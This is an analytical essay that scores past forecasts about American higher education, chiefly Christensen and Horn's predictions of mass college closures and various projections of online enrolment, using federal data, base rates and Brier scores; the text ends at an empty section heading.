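In December 2012 Caplan read in The Economist that Christensen expected "wholesale bankruptcies" among standard universities over the next decade. On Econlib (2012) he offered to bet Christensen $100 at even odds that at least 190 of U.S. News & World Report's top 200 national universities would still be in business on 1 January 2023.

Caplan's readers pointed out that this bet was too safe. Many of the 200 were state universities or had large endowments, and one reader doubted that a single research university had closed in fifty years. Christensen could have expected hundreds of weak colleges to fail and still agreed with Caplan about the top 200. A bet is most informative when the two sides give very different probabilities for its outcome, and here they might have given nearly the same one. Henderson suggested a better version, based on the percentage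 of all colleges that closed or merged. He thought he might bet on at least 6 or 7%.

Mark Zupan, the president of Alfred University in New York State, proposed a much larger bet in March 2019. Inside Higher Ed reported that Zupan would give $1 million to Christensen's institute if at least half of all traditional universities failed or merged by 2030. Otherwise, Christensen would give $1 million to Alfred's endowment. Alfred was a small private university that depended on tuition, the kind that Zupan said Christensen considered most at risk. In a statement from Alfred University (2019), Zupan argued from a base rate, saying that only a handful of nonprofit universities closed or merged each year and that online learning had not raised the number much. He added that people had made similar forecasts about radio and television.

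Christensen never replied, according to Newton in *That $1 Million Wager On The Future Of Colleges And Universities*. Zupan thought he was either too busy or did not believe his own prediction. But readers of Econlib (2019) pointed out that a professor might not have $1 million to risk, and that Christensen's church disapproved of gambling. The terms also differed slightly from his forecast. Inside Higher Ed reported the forecast as "as many as half" of private nonprofit colleges within 10 to 15 years of 2011. Zupan allowed about four more years, which made the bet easier for Christensen to win, but he turned an upper limit into a minimum and included public universities, which made it harder. Christensen's silence is therefore poor evidence of what he believed, and the number of closures is a better test of his forecast.

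### Why betting on no change usually pays

By January 2022 Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, on education and other subjects. If he had had an even chance of winning each bet, the odds against this record would have been more than eight million to one. With a 95% chance each time, he would win all 23 about 31% of the time. The record is good evidence that Caplan finds bets on favourable terms. It is weaker evidence about his calibration, because he could have accepted even odds whether he thought his chance was 60% or 99%. One reader concluded that betting on the status quo is profitable whenever someone offers even odds.

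Such offers are rare. Caplan wrote that getting anyone to bet even a dollar was normally "like pulling teeth". The people who do accept may be unusually confident, or may enjoy betting, as Henderson did. We therefore can't judge how accurate the wider group of forecasters was from a handful of wagers.

The no-change rule also has a serious weakness because it never predicts a break. Suppose a large change has a 10% chance of happening in any decade. A forecaster who always gives it no chance will average a Brier score of 0.10 in the long run, and one who correctly says 10% will average 0.09. It would take a great many decades to tell the two apart by their scores, but only the second gives a college any reason to prepare.

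Some parts of American higher education did change substantially, though not the part Caplan bet on. A no-change forecast would have missed the growth of online study. It would also have missed the decline of for-profit colleges, whose enrolment fell from 1.8 million in 2010 to 0.6 million in 2023, according to Winkelman and colleagues. For 2023, a no-change forecast made in 2010 would have been three times the actual figure, and one that extended the earlier trend would have been even further off, because for-profit colleges had been growing quickly before 2010.

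## Scoring the prediction that colleges would close

Clayton Christensen's forecast that half of American colleges would fail became one of the best-known predictions of the MOOC years. He made it several times, with different wording and deadlines, and other writers have often misdated it. A scorer has to separate the versions first, because one deadline passed in 2023 and another runs to 2031.

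### What Christensen and Horn said, and when

In March 2011 Christensen spoke at the annual meeting of the American Council on Education, an association that represents colleges. eCampus News reported that he expected a move away from traditional universities, probably within 20 years, but its article included no figure for closures.

Christensen put numbers on his prediction in 2013. In a video from that year, transcribed by the education technology analyst Hill (2019), he said that in 15 years "maybe half of the universities will be in bankruptcy, including the state schools". In EDUCAUSE Review's *Clayton Christensen* (2013), he said he would be "very surprised" if ten years passed without hundreds of universities going bankrupt. That November, he and Michael Horn, with whom he had founded a research institute, forecast more carefully in The New York Times that "the bottom 25 percent of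 every tier" would disappear or merge in the next 10 to 15 years (EdSurge, *Clayton Christensen*, 2013).

The most quoted version of Clayton Christensen's prediction is that "50 percent of the 4,000 colleges and universities in the U.S." would be bankrupt in 10 to 15 years. The Washington Examiner's *Prediction* places it at a symposium in "May", which Colgate University held and the Christensen Institute (2014) dated 5 May 2014. eCampus News' *Clayton Christensen argues that theory of disruptive innovation could have solutions* quotes him there as saying that half of universities would "either be liquidated or in bankruptcy" within 10 to 15 years. The last possible deadline is therefore May 2029. Muehlenbeck and Pineda (2019), in *Are More Colleges Closing?*, date the prediction earlier, to 2011. A reader of the Examiner article would take the prediction for a 2017 forecast with a deadline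 of 2032, because the article also describes a speech from 2017 as recent.

In 2017 Christensen said he still expected as many as half of colleges to go bankrupt or close within a decade, and added that he "might bet that it takes nine years rather than 10".

| When | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | A move away from traditional universities | 2031 |
| 2013, video | Perhaps half of universities bankrupt | 2028 |
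| 2013, interview | Hundreds of universities bankrupt | 2023 |
| November 2013, with Horn | Bottom 25% of every tier gone or merged | November 2023 to November 2028 |
| May 2014 | Half liquidated or bankrupt | May 2024 to May 2029 |
| 2017 | As many as half bankrupt or closed | 2026 or 2027 |

The prediction in the newspaper article is the fairest one to judge the two men by, because they wrote it down and counted mergers as well as closures. In a 2019 column, which Legal Insurrection's *Academics Who Predicted Closure of Private Colleges Stand By Their Analysis* quotes, they described the 50% figure as one of Christensen's "more casual predictions in front of audiences".

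Horn has since moved the deadline. *How Harvard hurts small colleges* (Horn, 2019) allowed another 15 years for a quarter of colleges to fail. Two months later he told Boston.com, in *The ‘perfect storm’ behind the recent college closings* (2019), that it would take 15 to 20 years and that 50% was "probably a little aggressive". *Selective universities won’t be disrupted* (Horn, 2024) described the original forecast as covering "the couple of decades ahead". *Why ‘higher ed’ will thrive as it gets disrupted* (Horn, 2025) still predicted that at least 25% would fail but gave no date. Forecasters should revise their views, but the 2013 forecast should still be scored against its original deadline.

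### Two forecasts from other writers

The journalist Nathan Harden went further, writing in The American Interest (2013) that half of the country's roughly 4,500 colleges would cease to exist within fifty years, "if not much sooner", and that nothing could stop the technology responsible. Nobody can score that prediction until the 2060s. Harden also predicted that Harvard would enrol ten million students within ten years, which would be more than half of all the students in American colleges. By Horn's figure, Western Governors and Southern New Hampshire, two very large online universities, together serve nearly half a million. Harden may have been thinking of free courses. If so, the score depends on whether someone who signs up and never returns counts as enrolled.

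The Australian arm of the accounting firm Ernst & Young published *University of the Future* in 2012. The firm expected the standard Australian university, with its broad teaching, research, large property holdings and big administrative staff, to become unviable in all but a few cases within 10 to 15 years, or by 2027 at the latest. Counting Australian universities would not test this prediction, because a university could abandon the old model and stay open.

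### What the federal counts show

NCES counts the institutions that grant degrees and take part in federal student aid.

| Sector | 2010–11 | 2013–14 | 2022–23 | Change from 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,656 | 1,625 | 1,599 | −1.6% |
| Private nonprofit | 1,630 | 1,675 | 1,614 | −3.6% |
| For-profit | 1,313 | 1,424 | 683 | −52.0% |
| All | 4,599 | 4,724 | 3,896 | −17.5% |

The combined number of public and nonprofit colleges fell 2.2%, from 3,286 in 2010–11 to 3,213 in 2022–23, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

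The total in the bottom row fits Christensen and Horn's forecast better. It has kept falling, to about 3,800 in 2024–25, according to Education Research Report's *New Data Release on Postsecondary Institutions and Degrees* (2025), which is about a fifth below the 2013–14 figure. If it continues at its recent pace, it will be down close to 25% by the 2028 deadline, and the forecast might look nearly correct judged on the total alone. But they predicted losses in "every tier", and for-profit colleges account for 741 of the 828 institutions that disappeared from the count by 2022–23.

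The for-profits were also the colleges that Christensen had expected to disrupt the others. In *The Innovative University* (2011), which Newton quotes in *Ten Years In, We Are Still Nowhere Close To Massive College Closures*, Christensen and Henry Eyring argued that current trends favoured online educators, "particularly the for-profit ones", and that more than 700 public and nonprofit universities outside the research elite were most at risk. Harden, by contrast, had counted for-profit colleges among the "bottom feeders" that would disappear or become vocational institutes.

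Horn answered this criticism in *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?* (2018). He wrote that he and Christensen had never called for-profits inherently disruptive, and that two of their favourite disruptors, Western Governors and Southern New Hampshire, were nonprofits. In their 2013 article, they had also complained that easy federal aid encouraged some for-profits to enrol students indiscriminately. But two years earlier, *Disrupting College* had found its new business model largely in for-profit colleges.

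### What a net count hides

The federal figures show the net change in the number of colleges, counting those that arrive minus those that leave. Kelchen (2018) pointed out in *Don't Expect a Wave of Private Nonprofit College Closures* that eight private nonprofit colleges closed in 2015–16, yet the number of such colleges rose from 1,672 to 1,701. A college can also leave the count without closing. NCES told Higher Ed Dive that recent losses included mergers and colleges that stayed open but lost their eligibility for federal aid.

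Reclassification distorts the count of four-year colleges in particular. According to NCES's *The Total Number of Higher Education Institutions Decreases by 2 Percent* (2024), 16 two-year institutions became four-year ones in a single year. Branch campuses also complicate the count, because some report separately and others report under the parent university. Pennsylvania State University will close seven campuses after spring 2027, and the effect on the count will depend on how each one reports.

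Muehlenbeck and Pineda, who worked for the American Council on Education, found 53 nonprofit closures from 2015 to 2019. Kelchen, Ritter and Webber (2025), in *Colleges Are Closing. Who Might Be Next?*, put the number from 2022 to 2024 at more than four dozen. The best running list for later years is Farrington (2026), *9 Colleges Closing In 2026*, which gives Inside Higher Ed's counts of 16 announced closures in 2024 and at least 15 in 2025. Farrington's own list for 2026 has nine colleges, but three announced their closures in 2025, so adding the two years would count those three twice. The other six and the University of Providence in Montana, which announced in October that it would close in 2027, make at least seven new announcements in 2026.

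These sources list about 123 closures but don't cover 2014, 2020 or 2021. Adding a generous 15 for each missing year brings the total to about 170. That is 5% of the 3,300 public and nonprofit colleges in 2013–14, or 10% of the private nonprofits if all the closures were private. The total is rough, because some sources count by the date of closure and others by the date of announcement, but it is far below the roughly 825 closures the forecast required.

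Counting mergers as closures would not make up the difference. Horn cited a count of 40 mergers between 2010 and 2017, and Farrington lists four that colleges completed in 2026, with eight more in progress. One of the eight involves Pomona College, which agreed this October to become the parent of the struggling Claremont Graduate University. According to Colgate University's *Question of the day*, Pomona's president at the time was one of six liberal arts college presidents who responded to Christensen's forecast at the Colgate symposium. Their reactions ranged from "not worried" to "only the paranoid survive".

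The deadline for the 25% forecast is November 2028, and several hundred public and nonprofit colleges would now have to fail within two years for it to come true. The 50% forecasts would require well over a thousand failures. The prediction of hundreds of bankruptcies by 2023 was wrong for traditional universities, the ones Christensen was describing. If "very surprised" meant he was 90% sure, his Brier score for that prediction is 0.81.

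### What the base rates suggested

Kelchen and colleagues followed 8,633 institutions and identified 1,671 whose main campus closed between 1996 and 2023. Their data include colleges that do not grant degrees.

| Share that closed, 1996–2023 | Four-year | Two-year |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Private nonprofit | 7.1% | 20.8% |
| For-profit | 21.1% | 32.7% |

At this pace, about 4% of private nonprofit four-year colleges would close in 15 years. Christensen and Horn could not have known about the later closures in 2013, but the rate in earlier years was similar. Muehlenbeck and Pineda counted 87 nonprofit closures in the 1990s and 60 in the 2000s, or about 3% of public and nonprofit colleges every 15 years. The credit-rating agency Moody's, whose figures Horn used, reported five closures and two or three mergers a year among 2,300 four-year colleges from 2004 to 2014, or about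 5% in 15 years with mergers included. A forecast based on these rates would have been far more accurate than 25%.

The base rate was still somewhat too low because closures became more common. They averaged six a year in the 2000s and about eight in the 2010s, and have since risen to about 15. In 2019 Muehlenbeck and Pineda thought the record 20 nonprofit closures in 2016–17 were a one-year aberration, which now looks too optimistic. Kelchen expected the rate to "only tick up slightly" in the decade after 2018, but it nearly doubled, though about 99% of private nonprofit colleges still stay open each year. Moody's had predicted in 2015 that closures would triple to about 15 a year by 2017. Hill found that they had not, so Moody's was roughly right about the level but several years early.

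Weak colleges can last for decades. In 1972, Alexander Astin and Calvin Lee identified 491 vulnerable colleges, all small and private, with open or nearly open admissions and few resources. More than four decades later, Melissa Tarrant and colleagues found that 80 had closed, 354 were still independent private nonprofits, and 57 had changed in some other way. Even if all 57 count as failures, 28% of these vulnerable colleges failed over more than forty years. Christensen and Horn expected nearly the same share of all colleges to fail in 15 years or less.

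### Horn's defence: it was the money

In his 2018 article Horn argued that critics had misread the forecast. Disruptive innovation was "only part of why Christensen originally made his prediction", he wrote, and the main reason was that colleges could no longer cover their costs. Private colleges were discounting their published tuition for first-year students by half on average. Costs kept rising, and the number of 18-year-olds would start to drop sharply in some regions from 2026. Competition from online providers would then add to colleges' financial problems.

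The original statements partly support him. In the EDUCAUSE Review interview, Christensen said that a 10% fall in prices would bankrupt the vast majority of traditional universities, and the New York Times article mentioned "a broken business model". But Christian's *Innovation imperative* reproduces an excerpt from that article that compares online education to the steamships that replaced sailing ships, and introduces the 25% figure with "the theory predicts". By 2019 Christensen and Horn were writing that colleges were not in trouble "primarily because of disruptive innovation". If a quarter of colleges eventually close because there are too few 18-year-olds, the prediction will have come true, but the closures will provide little evidence about the internet's effect on colleges.

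The financial argument also did poorly as a forecast. Horn considered colleges to be in danger when their discount rate was above 35%. The average rate reached 51% in 2022, according to Kelchen and colleagues, yet nearly all the colleges were still open. Annual losses are a weak predictor of closure too. Kelchen (2026) reports in *Examining the Frequency of Financial Losses in Higher Education* that 17% of public colleges, 31% of private nonprofits and 37% of for-profits lost money in fiscal 2024, a good year for the stock market. Repeated losses do raise the risk. More than a quarter of the colleges that closed had lost money in at least three of the previous five years, about twice the rate among survivors, but most of the colleges that closed had not lost money that often.

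An earlier warning could have made an economist more cautious about predicting closures. In 1971 Earl Cheit, a business school dean at Berkeley, saw that spending was growing faster than income at Stanford, New York University and Boston College, and concluded that they were "headed for trouble". New York University and Boston College did come close to closing in the 1970s, but both recovered.

Horn gave the best explanation of what he had missed. In *Has the demise of colleges been greatly exaggerated?* (Horn, 2021), he acknowledged that colleges had made much deeper cuts than he had thought possible. Some had closed whole departments, which allowed them to dismiss tenured professors whose salaries he had treated as a fixed cost. He also suspected that federal pandemic money was keeping some colleges alive. Kelchen had earlier criticised Christensen for overlooking alumni loyalty. Christensen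 did mention it at Colgate, where he predicted that universities in trouble would survive only because of alumni donations, but he didn't lower his estimate of how many would close.

### Forecasting which colleges will close

Kelchen and colleagues instead estimated each college's risk of closing separately. They gave a computer two decades of records on private colleges, including enrolment, staff, debt, cash, local employment and which colleges had closed. Their method uses decision trees, which are chains of if-then questions. For example, the first question might be whether enrolment has fallen sharply and, if it has, the next might be how much cash the college holds. The method can use colleges with gaps in their records, which older statistical methods often discard.

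The researchers then looked at the 100 colleges that each method rated most likely to close. Within three years, 84 of the decision-tree model's 100 had closed, compared with 61 for a conventional statistical model and 47 for one built on the government's financial measures. No group in the table above would have more than about 4% of its colleges close in a typical three-year period, so the decision-tree model was very good at separating colleges that closed from those that didn't. But the test used closures that had already happened, which are easier to predict than new ones. Nearly three-quarters of the closures in the data were at two-year for-profit colleges, so the 84 may include few of the small nonprofit colleges that Christensen and Horn had in mind.

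The same researchers estimated that a 15% fall in enrolment over five years would lead to 4.6 extra closures a year among private colleges, and that a sudden 15% fall could lead to as many as 80 extra closures in one year. They think these estimates are probably low, because they assumed that a college's costs would shrink along with its enrolment.

Huron Consulting is much more pessimistic. It projects that 442 of about 1,700 private nonprofit colleges could close or merge within ten years. That is 26%, almost the same share that Christensen and Horn gave in 2013, and would require about 44 closures or mergers a year, more than twice the recent rate. The slower rate before 2026 doesn't rule this out, because the number of 18-year-olds is only now beginning to fall. But the projection is as hard to score as Christensen's "maybe half", because it says only that the colleges "could" close or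 merge.

Forecasts about named colleges will be easier to check, and Massachusetts will soon have some. Private colleges there must post a public notice by 31 December 2026 if they risk falling short of their obligations over the next 18 months. By mid-2028, researchers will be able to count how many colleges closed after posting a notice and how many closed without posting one.

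## Scoring forecasts of how many students would study online

Most colleges stayed open, and online study spread through them. IPEDS, the federal data system, first recorded it in autumn 2012, when 26.1% of American students were taking at least one online course. According to On EdTech, the share rose to about 37% in 2019, jumped to 74.1% in the first autumn of the pandemic, and fell to 54.8% in 2024. In 2024, 26.5% of students were fully online. Forecasters who expected much more online study were right about the direction, but most who gave numbers for about five years ahead were badly wrong.

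### What the counts include

The autumn figures cover students enrolled on one date, usually in mid-October, so a student who studies on campus in autumn and takes an online course in spring isn't counted as an online student. Colleges also report how many different students they taught from July to June, and since 2019–20 that count has shown how many studied online. According to On EdTech, the twelve-month count better captures working adults, who often start at other times of year or take short terms. It gives a higher online share, 65.6% for 2024–25. A forecast of 60% for 2024 would be right only by the twelve-month count.

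In the twelve-month figures, about two-thirds of both undergraduates and graduate students take online courses, but graduate students are more likely to be fully online. On EdTech reports that 37.3% of undergraduates mixed online and campus courses and 28.4% were fully online. Among graduate students, 20.6% mixed the two and 44.5% were fully online.

The only national series for the years before 2012 comes from surveys of colleges by Elaine Allen and Jeff Seaman. *Review Session* (Seaman, Allen and Seaman, 2024), a retrospective on the project, puts the number of students taking an online course at 1.6 million in 2002 and 6.7 million in 2011. These counts seem to have been too high. For autumn 2012, the one year that both sources cover, *Grade Change* (Allen and Seaman, 2014) reported 7.1 million online students, or 33.5% of all students, while IPEDS recorded about 5.4 million. Different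 definitions explain little of the gap. The surveys counted a course as online if at least 80% of its content was online, but Seaman and Allen found that at most 1 or 2% of these courses were less than fully online. Forecasters who relied on the surveys therefore probably started from too high a figure.

### The forecasts and their errors

The table compares forecasts by two market-research firms, International Data Corporation (IDC) and Ambient Insight, with forecasts by colleges and education writers. The outcomes up to 2004 come from the Allen and Seaman surveys, and the later enrolment figures are federal autumn counts.

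| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC: distance students in 2002 | About 1999 | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 37% too high |
| Colleges: online students in 2003 | 2003 | 1.92 million | 1.97 million | 3% too low |
| Colleges: online students in 2004 | 2004 | 2.63 million | 2.33 million | 13% too high |
| Ambient Insight: fully online students in 2014 | 2009 | 3.55 million | 2.86 million | 24% too high |
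| Ambient Insight: all online students in 2014 | 2009 | 22.2 million | 5.8 million | Nearly 4 times the actual figure |
| Ambient Insight: all online students in 2015 | About 2011 | 25 million | 6.0 million | More than 4 times the actual figure |
| Christensen and colleagues: share online in 2014 | 2011 | 50% | 28.3% | 22 points too high |
| Academic leaders: share online in 2018 | 2013 | Over 50% | 35.2% | At least 15 points too high |

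The IDC and Ambient Insight forecasts can't be traced to an original report. Both firms sold their research, and the figures in circulation come from press summaries, which seldom explain who was counted.

### Market research: IDC and Ambient Insight

In its first forecast, IDC expected the number of distance students to roughly triple from 710,000 in 1998 and reach 15% of all students by 2002, according to ClickZ's *Distance Learning Grows Thanks to Net*. The 37% error in the table applies only if IDC meant online students. If it meant distance students of every kind, the forecast may have been too low. Education Week (2000) reported a federal count of about 1.6 million in audio, video and computer courses in 1997–98, more than twice IDC's starting figure for 1998. The federal count probably included some students more than once, but it had doubled in three years. If it had kept growing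 at a similar pace, it would have passed IDC's forecast of 2.2 million well before 2002.

IDC also expected about 85% of colleges to offer distance courses by 2002, but Seaman and Allen found that 71.7% offered online courses that year. In 2001 the firm predicted that the share would reach almost 90% within three years and that online learning would grow by 33% a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Net study fever hits America* (2001). But the share of colleges was still 86.5% in 2012, and the number of online students grew by 23% in 2003 and 18% in 2004.

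Scorers should be wary of press summaries, because two of them differ on what this forecast counted. Times Higher Education wrote that the number of "courses" would grow from 1,500 to more than 3,300. Stevens, in *Major Growth Spurt Predicted For E-Learning*, applied the same numbers to colleges. Stevens must be right, because 3,300 is almost 90% of the 3,700 colleges in the country by Education Week's figure.

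Ambient Insight made a much larger error. Campus Technology's *Most College Students To Take Classes Online by 2014* (2009) reported the firm's forecast that in 2014, 3.55 million students would study entirely online, 18.65 million would take some of their classes online, and 5.14 million would study entirely in classrooms. The actual number who took no online courses that autumn was 14.7 million. A forecast of no change would have been more accurate, since the firm's own figure for classroom-only students in 2009 was 15.14 million, within 3% of the 2014 outcome.

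Part of the forecast's error came from its starting point. Ambient Insight estimated that nearly 12 million students were already taking online classes in 2009, while Allen and Seaman's survey, itself probably too high, found 5.6 million. The firm may have included campus courses that put some of their material on the web. It also assumed a total of 27 million students, compared with about 20 million in the autumn counts. Using shares instead of numbers removes some of this difference, but the forecast still implies that 81% of students would be taking online classes in 2014, a share that the autumn count did not reach even in 2020.

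The forecast for fully online students is much more accurate when expressed as a share of all students. It implies 13.0%, and the actual figure was 13.9%. Almost all of the firm's error was in its forecast for students who mix online and campus courses. But Bates (2009), in *Continued growth forecast for US HE online enrolments*, reported that the majority of students would be taking courses "fully online" by 2014, which greatly exaggerated the most accurate part of the forecast.

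Ambient Insight's next forecast was worse. *Online learning set for explosive growth as traditional classrooms decline* (Nagel, 2011) reported the firm's prediction that 25 million students would take classes online by 2015. The country's degree-granting colleges had only 20.3 million students in total that autumn.

### Christensen's curve

Christensen and colleagues projected that 50% of students would study online in 2014, based on figures of about 10% in 2003 and nearly 30% in autumn 2009. According to a passage quoted by e-Literate, Christensen and Horn believed that a new technology almost always replaces an old one along an S-curve, in which growth is slow at first, then steep, then slow again as few users of the old product remain.

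One way to extend such a curve is to track the ratio of users of the new technology to users of the old. That ratio almost quadrupled in six years, from 10:90 in 2003 to 30:70 in 2009. If it had kept growing at that rate, about 57% of students would have been online in 2014. A straight line through the same two points gives 47%. The projection of 50% was only slightly higher than the straight-line forecast, and both were far above the federal figure of 28.3%.

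Some of that gap comes from the change of data source. If the surveys had exceeded the federal count by as much in 2014 as in 2012, they would have shown about 36%, and the projection would still have been 14 points too high.

Michael Horn (2015), in *Report that says online learning growth is slowing misses big picture*, blamed the measure, pointing out that the surveys left out courses that mixed online and classroom teaching, as well as unaccredited providers such as coding bootcamps. He conceded that disruption might take "somewhat longer" than many had forecast. Wanting a broader measure is reasonable, but the 2011 projection should be scored on the narrower count, because it was for students taking at least one online course and its past figures came from that count.

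### What colleges expected

Colleges forecast their combined online enrolment fairly well one year ahead. In spring 2003 Allen and Seaman asked them how many online students they would have that autumn. Their answers added up to 1.92 million, and *Entering the Mainstream* (Allen and Seaman, 2004) reported an actual total of 1.97 million. The colleges' forecast for 2004 was 13% too high. Adding the previous year's increase to the 2003 total would have missed the 2004 figure by less than half a percent.

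Seaman and colleagues later recalled that the combined forecasts had come within a few percent of the outcome "year after year", but the 2004 forecast missed by more than that. A forecast can also be mistaken for the outcome. Trotter (2004) wrote in *Education Report Roundup*, an Education Week article, that about 2.6 million students "are taking courses online this fall". That figure was the colleges' prediction, so anyone who checked the prediction against the article would have found it almost perfect.

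Forecasts for individual colleges were much less accurate than the forecast for total online enrolment. *Growing by Degrees* (Allen and Seaman, 2005) found that among colleges that expected their online enrolment to grow by at least 2%, half grew and 42% shrank. Among colleges that expected no change, 64% grew. The forecasts therefore did not help identify which colleges would grow, although many of the errors cancelled out in the total.

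Academic leaders were less accurate when forecasting five years ahead. In 2013 Allen and Seaman told chief academic officers that about a third of students were taking an online course, and asked how likely it was that a majority would be doing so in five years. Nearly two-thirds answered "very likely", another quarter answered "likely", and only 1% thought it not at all likely. Leaders had given much the same answers in 2011, and many of the college presidents surveyed by Pew Research Center (2011) expected something similar of their own students by 2021.

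The actual share in autumn 2018 was 35.2%, or about 45% if adjusted for the higher survey counts. The leaders also had some reason for doubt at the time, because extending the survey's own ten-year trend gives 48% for 2018. A majority was therefore possible, but the trend didn't justify such wide agreement that one was likely.

In *The College of 2020*, a 2009 report by the Chronicle of Higher Education's research arm, almost a third of 121 institutions said that by 2020 students would be taking "up to 60 percent" of their courses entirely online. This forecast can't be scored, because "up to 60 percent" includes every figure from zero to 60. The report's summary also doesn't give the other institutions' forecasts.

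In the same report, Harris Miller, who led the trade association for for-profit colleges, expected them to educate 15% of all students by 2020, up from 7%. Their share was 5.3% in autumn 2022, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. A forecast of no change would have been off by less than two percentage points.

### Forecasts that were too low or nearly right

Some people underestimated online study. In 2005 Allen and Seaman described sceptics who thought it was growing mainly in non-credit courses and other peripheral programmes. Allen and Seaman's own survey already contradicted this, since 62.5% of institutions that taught undergraduates in classrooms also offered undergraduate courses online.

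Allen was too cautious about private colleges. She told The Statesman (2003) that many of those without online courses might avoid them because their professors distrusted teaching outside the lecture hall. But the share of private nonprofit colleges with complete online programmes more than doubled, from 22.1% in 2002 to 48.4% in 2012. In autumn 2024, 46.2% of students at private nonprofits were taking at least one online course, according to the Postsecondary National Policy Institute's *Distance Learners in Higher Education*.

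Other observers kept expecting growth to level off. Allen and Seaman suggested in 2005 that the growth rate might have plateaued, but the number of online students then rose 36.5% in a single year. Kaya, in *Enrollment in online courses increases at the highest rate ever*, wrote that a 21% rise in 2009 came despite similar predictions. Campus Technology's *Explosive Online Education Growth Could Slow* (2010) had better timing, since growth fell to 10% that autumn and 6% two years later.

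In the surveys, the number of online students rose by an average of about 568,000 a year. That increase is 35% growth when there are 1.6 million online students but only 9% when there are 6 million, so a falling growth rate is easy to mistake for a plateau even when enrollment is rising steadily. In 2014 Allen and Seaman again saw signs of an approaching plateau, but the federal figures kept rising in nearly a straight line until the pandemic.

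Gerald Heeger, the president of the University of Maryland University College, best described what happened. His university already had 40,000 online enrolments when he told The Christian Science Monitor in October 2000 (*Every university has e-learning in its future*) that Drucker had "probably overstated the case" about the end of the university. He expected online study to be "mainstreamed in every university", in a form that suited each one's mission. Some traditional students might take "a course or two online from their dorm room" and the rest of their courses in the usual way.

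More undergraduates now mix online and campus courses than study fully online, as Heeger's example suggested. Heeger's "every university" was a slight exaggeration, because 13.5% of institutions still had no online courses in 2012. But these were mostly very small, and by 2015 such colleges enrolled only 2.1% of students. Heeger gave no date or percentage, so this forecast was much easier to get right than Ambient Insight's. It still contradicted other people's expectations at the time that online study would stay marginal or that it would replace the campus.

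### When a pandemic makes a forecast come true

The academic leaders' majority arrived in autumn 2020, two years after their deadline, because colleges had closed their classrooms. To see how much difference the pandemic made, a scorer can extend the trend from 2012 to 2019 for another five years:

37 + 5 × (37 − 26.1) / 7 = 44.8%

The actual figure for 2024 was 54.8%, so the trend forecast was 10 points too low. A no-change forecast would have been almost 18 points too low. At the earlier pace, online students would not have become a majority until about 2028.

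A forecast that came true for a reason its author never considered should still count as correct, because a probability should cover every way an event could happen, including unlikely ones. If scorers ignore successes that depended on a pandemic, they should also excuse failures that a pandemic caused, and nearly any forecast for the 2020s could then be argued either way. It is fairer to score the outcome as the forecast defined it and judge the forecaster's explanation separately. *The College of 2020* expected students to move online for convenience and lower cost, and the jump in 2020 is not evidence for that explanation.

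The years since are better evidence, because students could return to classrooms. On EdTech notes that many people expected the unpopular video classes of 2020 to turn students against online study. In autumn 2023, 33% of professors told Seaman and colleagues that they had become more pessimistic about online learning, and 20% that they had become more optimistic. Yet the share of students taking online courses settled well above the old trend, and the twelve-month figure stayed within a range of 0.4 points over the latest three years. That suggests lasting demand for online courses, although colleges had also built many more of them during the emergency and had reason to keep using them.

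The pandemic was also more foreseeable than it may seem. The Online Learning Consortium's *Learning on Demand* (2009) reported that, during that year's H1N1 flu outbreak, over two-thirds of institutions had a formal plan for disruption, and 67% of those plans included moving classes online. Forecasters could likewise have allowed a small chance that such an event would cause a sudden jump in online enrolment.

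The exact scoring date matters more than usual in a year like 2020. The share of students who were fully online was 17.5% in autumn 2019 and 45.3% in autumn 2020, so a forecast of 30% "by 2020" would be wrong if scored in January 2020 and right if scored that October. By 2024 the share had fallen back below the forecast, to 26.5%.

A scorer also has to avoid counting the same surprise many times. Suppose someone in 2019 made ten forecasts about online study in 2020, giving each large increase a 10% chance, and all ten increases happened. Her Brier score would be 0.81, which would suggest that she was very badly calibrated. But one pandemic caused all ten increases, so her misses are closer to one piece of evidence about her judgement than to ten.

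## Scoring surveys and panels of experts

Pew Research Center and Elon University ran surveys about the future of education in 2004 and 2011. Most people in both surveys chose predictions of changes that came late or not at all. Over much the same period, panels of specialists chose technologies for the Horizon Reports, a yearly forecast of what colleges and schools would soon adopt. The Horizon Reports are harder to judge because the main attempts to check them counted research papers instead of what colleges adopted.

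### The 2004 survey

The first survey contained 14 predictions, and 1,286 people answered it between 20 September and 1 November 2004 (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, *The Future of the Internet*, 2005). The prediction on education was that students would increasingly set the pace of learning, and that within ten years a majority of them would do some of their schooling in virtual classes, alongside people with similar interests and abilities.

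Of the respondents, 57% agreed, 18% disagreed, 9% challenged the prediction and 17% gave no answer. Among those who answered, 68% agreed. Scorers should take these figures from the original report, because the comments page in Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* gives 59%, 15% and 8%, which are the report's figures for a separate prediction about surveillance.

The prediction was wrong for colleges. In autumn 2014, 28.3% of American college students were taking any online course. The share first passed half in autumn 2020, six years late and during the pandemic. Counting every online course is also generous to the prediction, because colleges generally group online students by the course they signed up for, as they do on campus, and not by shared interests and skills. The prediction also covered schoolchildren, who far outnumber college students.

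Fox and colleagues acknowledged that some of their predictions contained several statements, and that respondents often accepted one and rejected another. One respondent complained about questions in which A causes B and B causes C, because he might expect A and B but not C. A prediction that combines several claims is less likely to come true than any one of them. If three independent claims each have an 80% chance of coming true, there is a 51% chance that all three will.

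The survey also asked what had surprised respondents over the previous decade. Many people in the 1990s had expected schools to change quickly, and many respondents were "startled that educational institutions have changed so little". Yet when they rated from 1 to 10 how much the internet would change 11 institutions and activities over the next ten years, education averaged 7.98. Only news and publishing scored higher, at 8.46, and religion came last at 4.69. Respondents may have had reason to expect faster change in education than in the previous decade, since only 34% of American adults had broadband at home or work in early 2004. But the slow first decade was their best evidence of how fast schools change, and most of them seem to have given it little weight.

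One respondent, Gary Bachula of Internet2, a university networking consortium, wrote that schools and colleges had resisted change more than he would have predicted ten years earlier, so he expected the shift to take longer than a decade. He was right, but he also expected an "avalanche" once an older institution competed aggressively online. Online enrolment instead grew in nearly a straight line until the pandemic. Benjamin Compaine, who had edited a book on the digital divide, said his safest prediction was that classrooms would still predominate in ten years, and they did. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, wrote by contrast that the internet would "replace schools".

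### The 2011 survey

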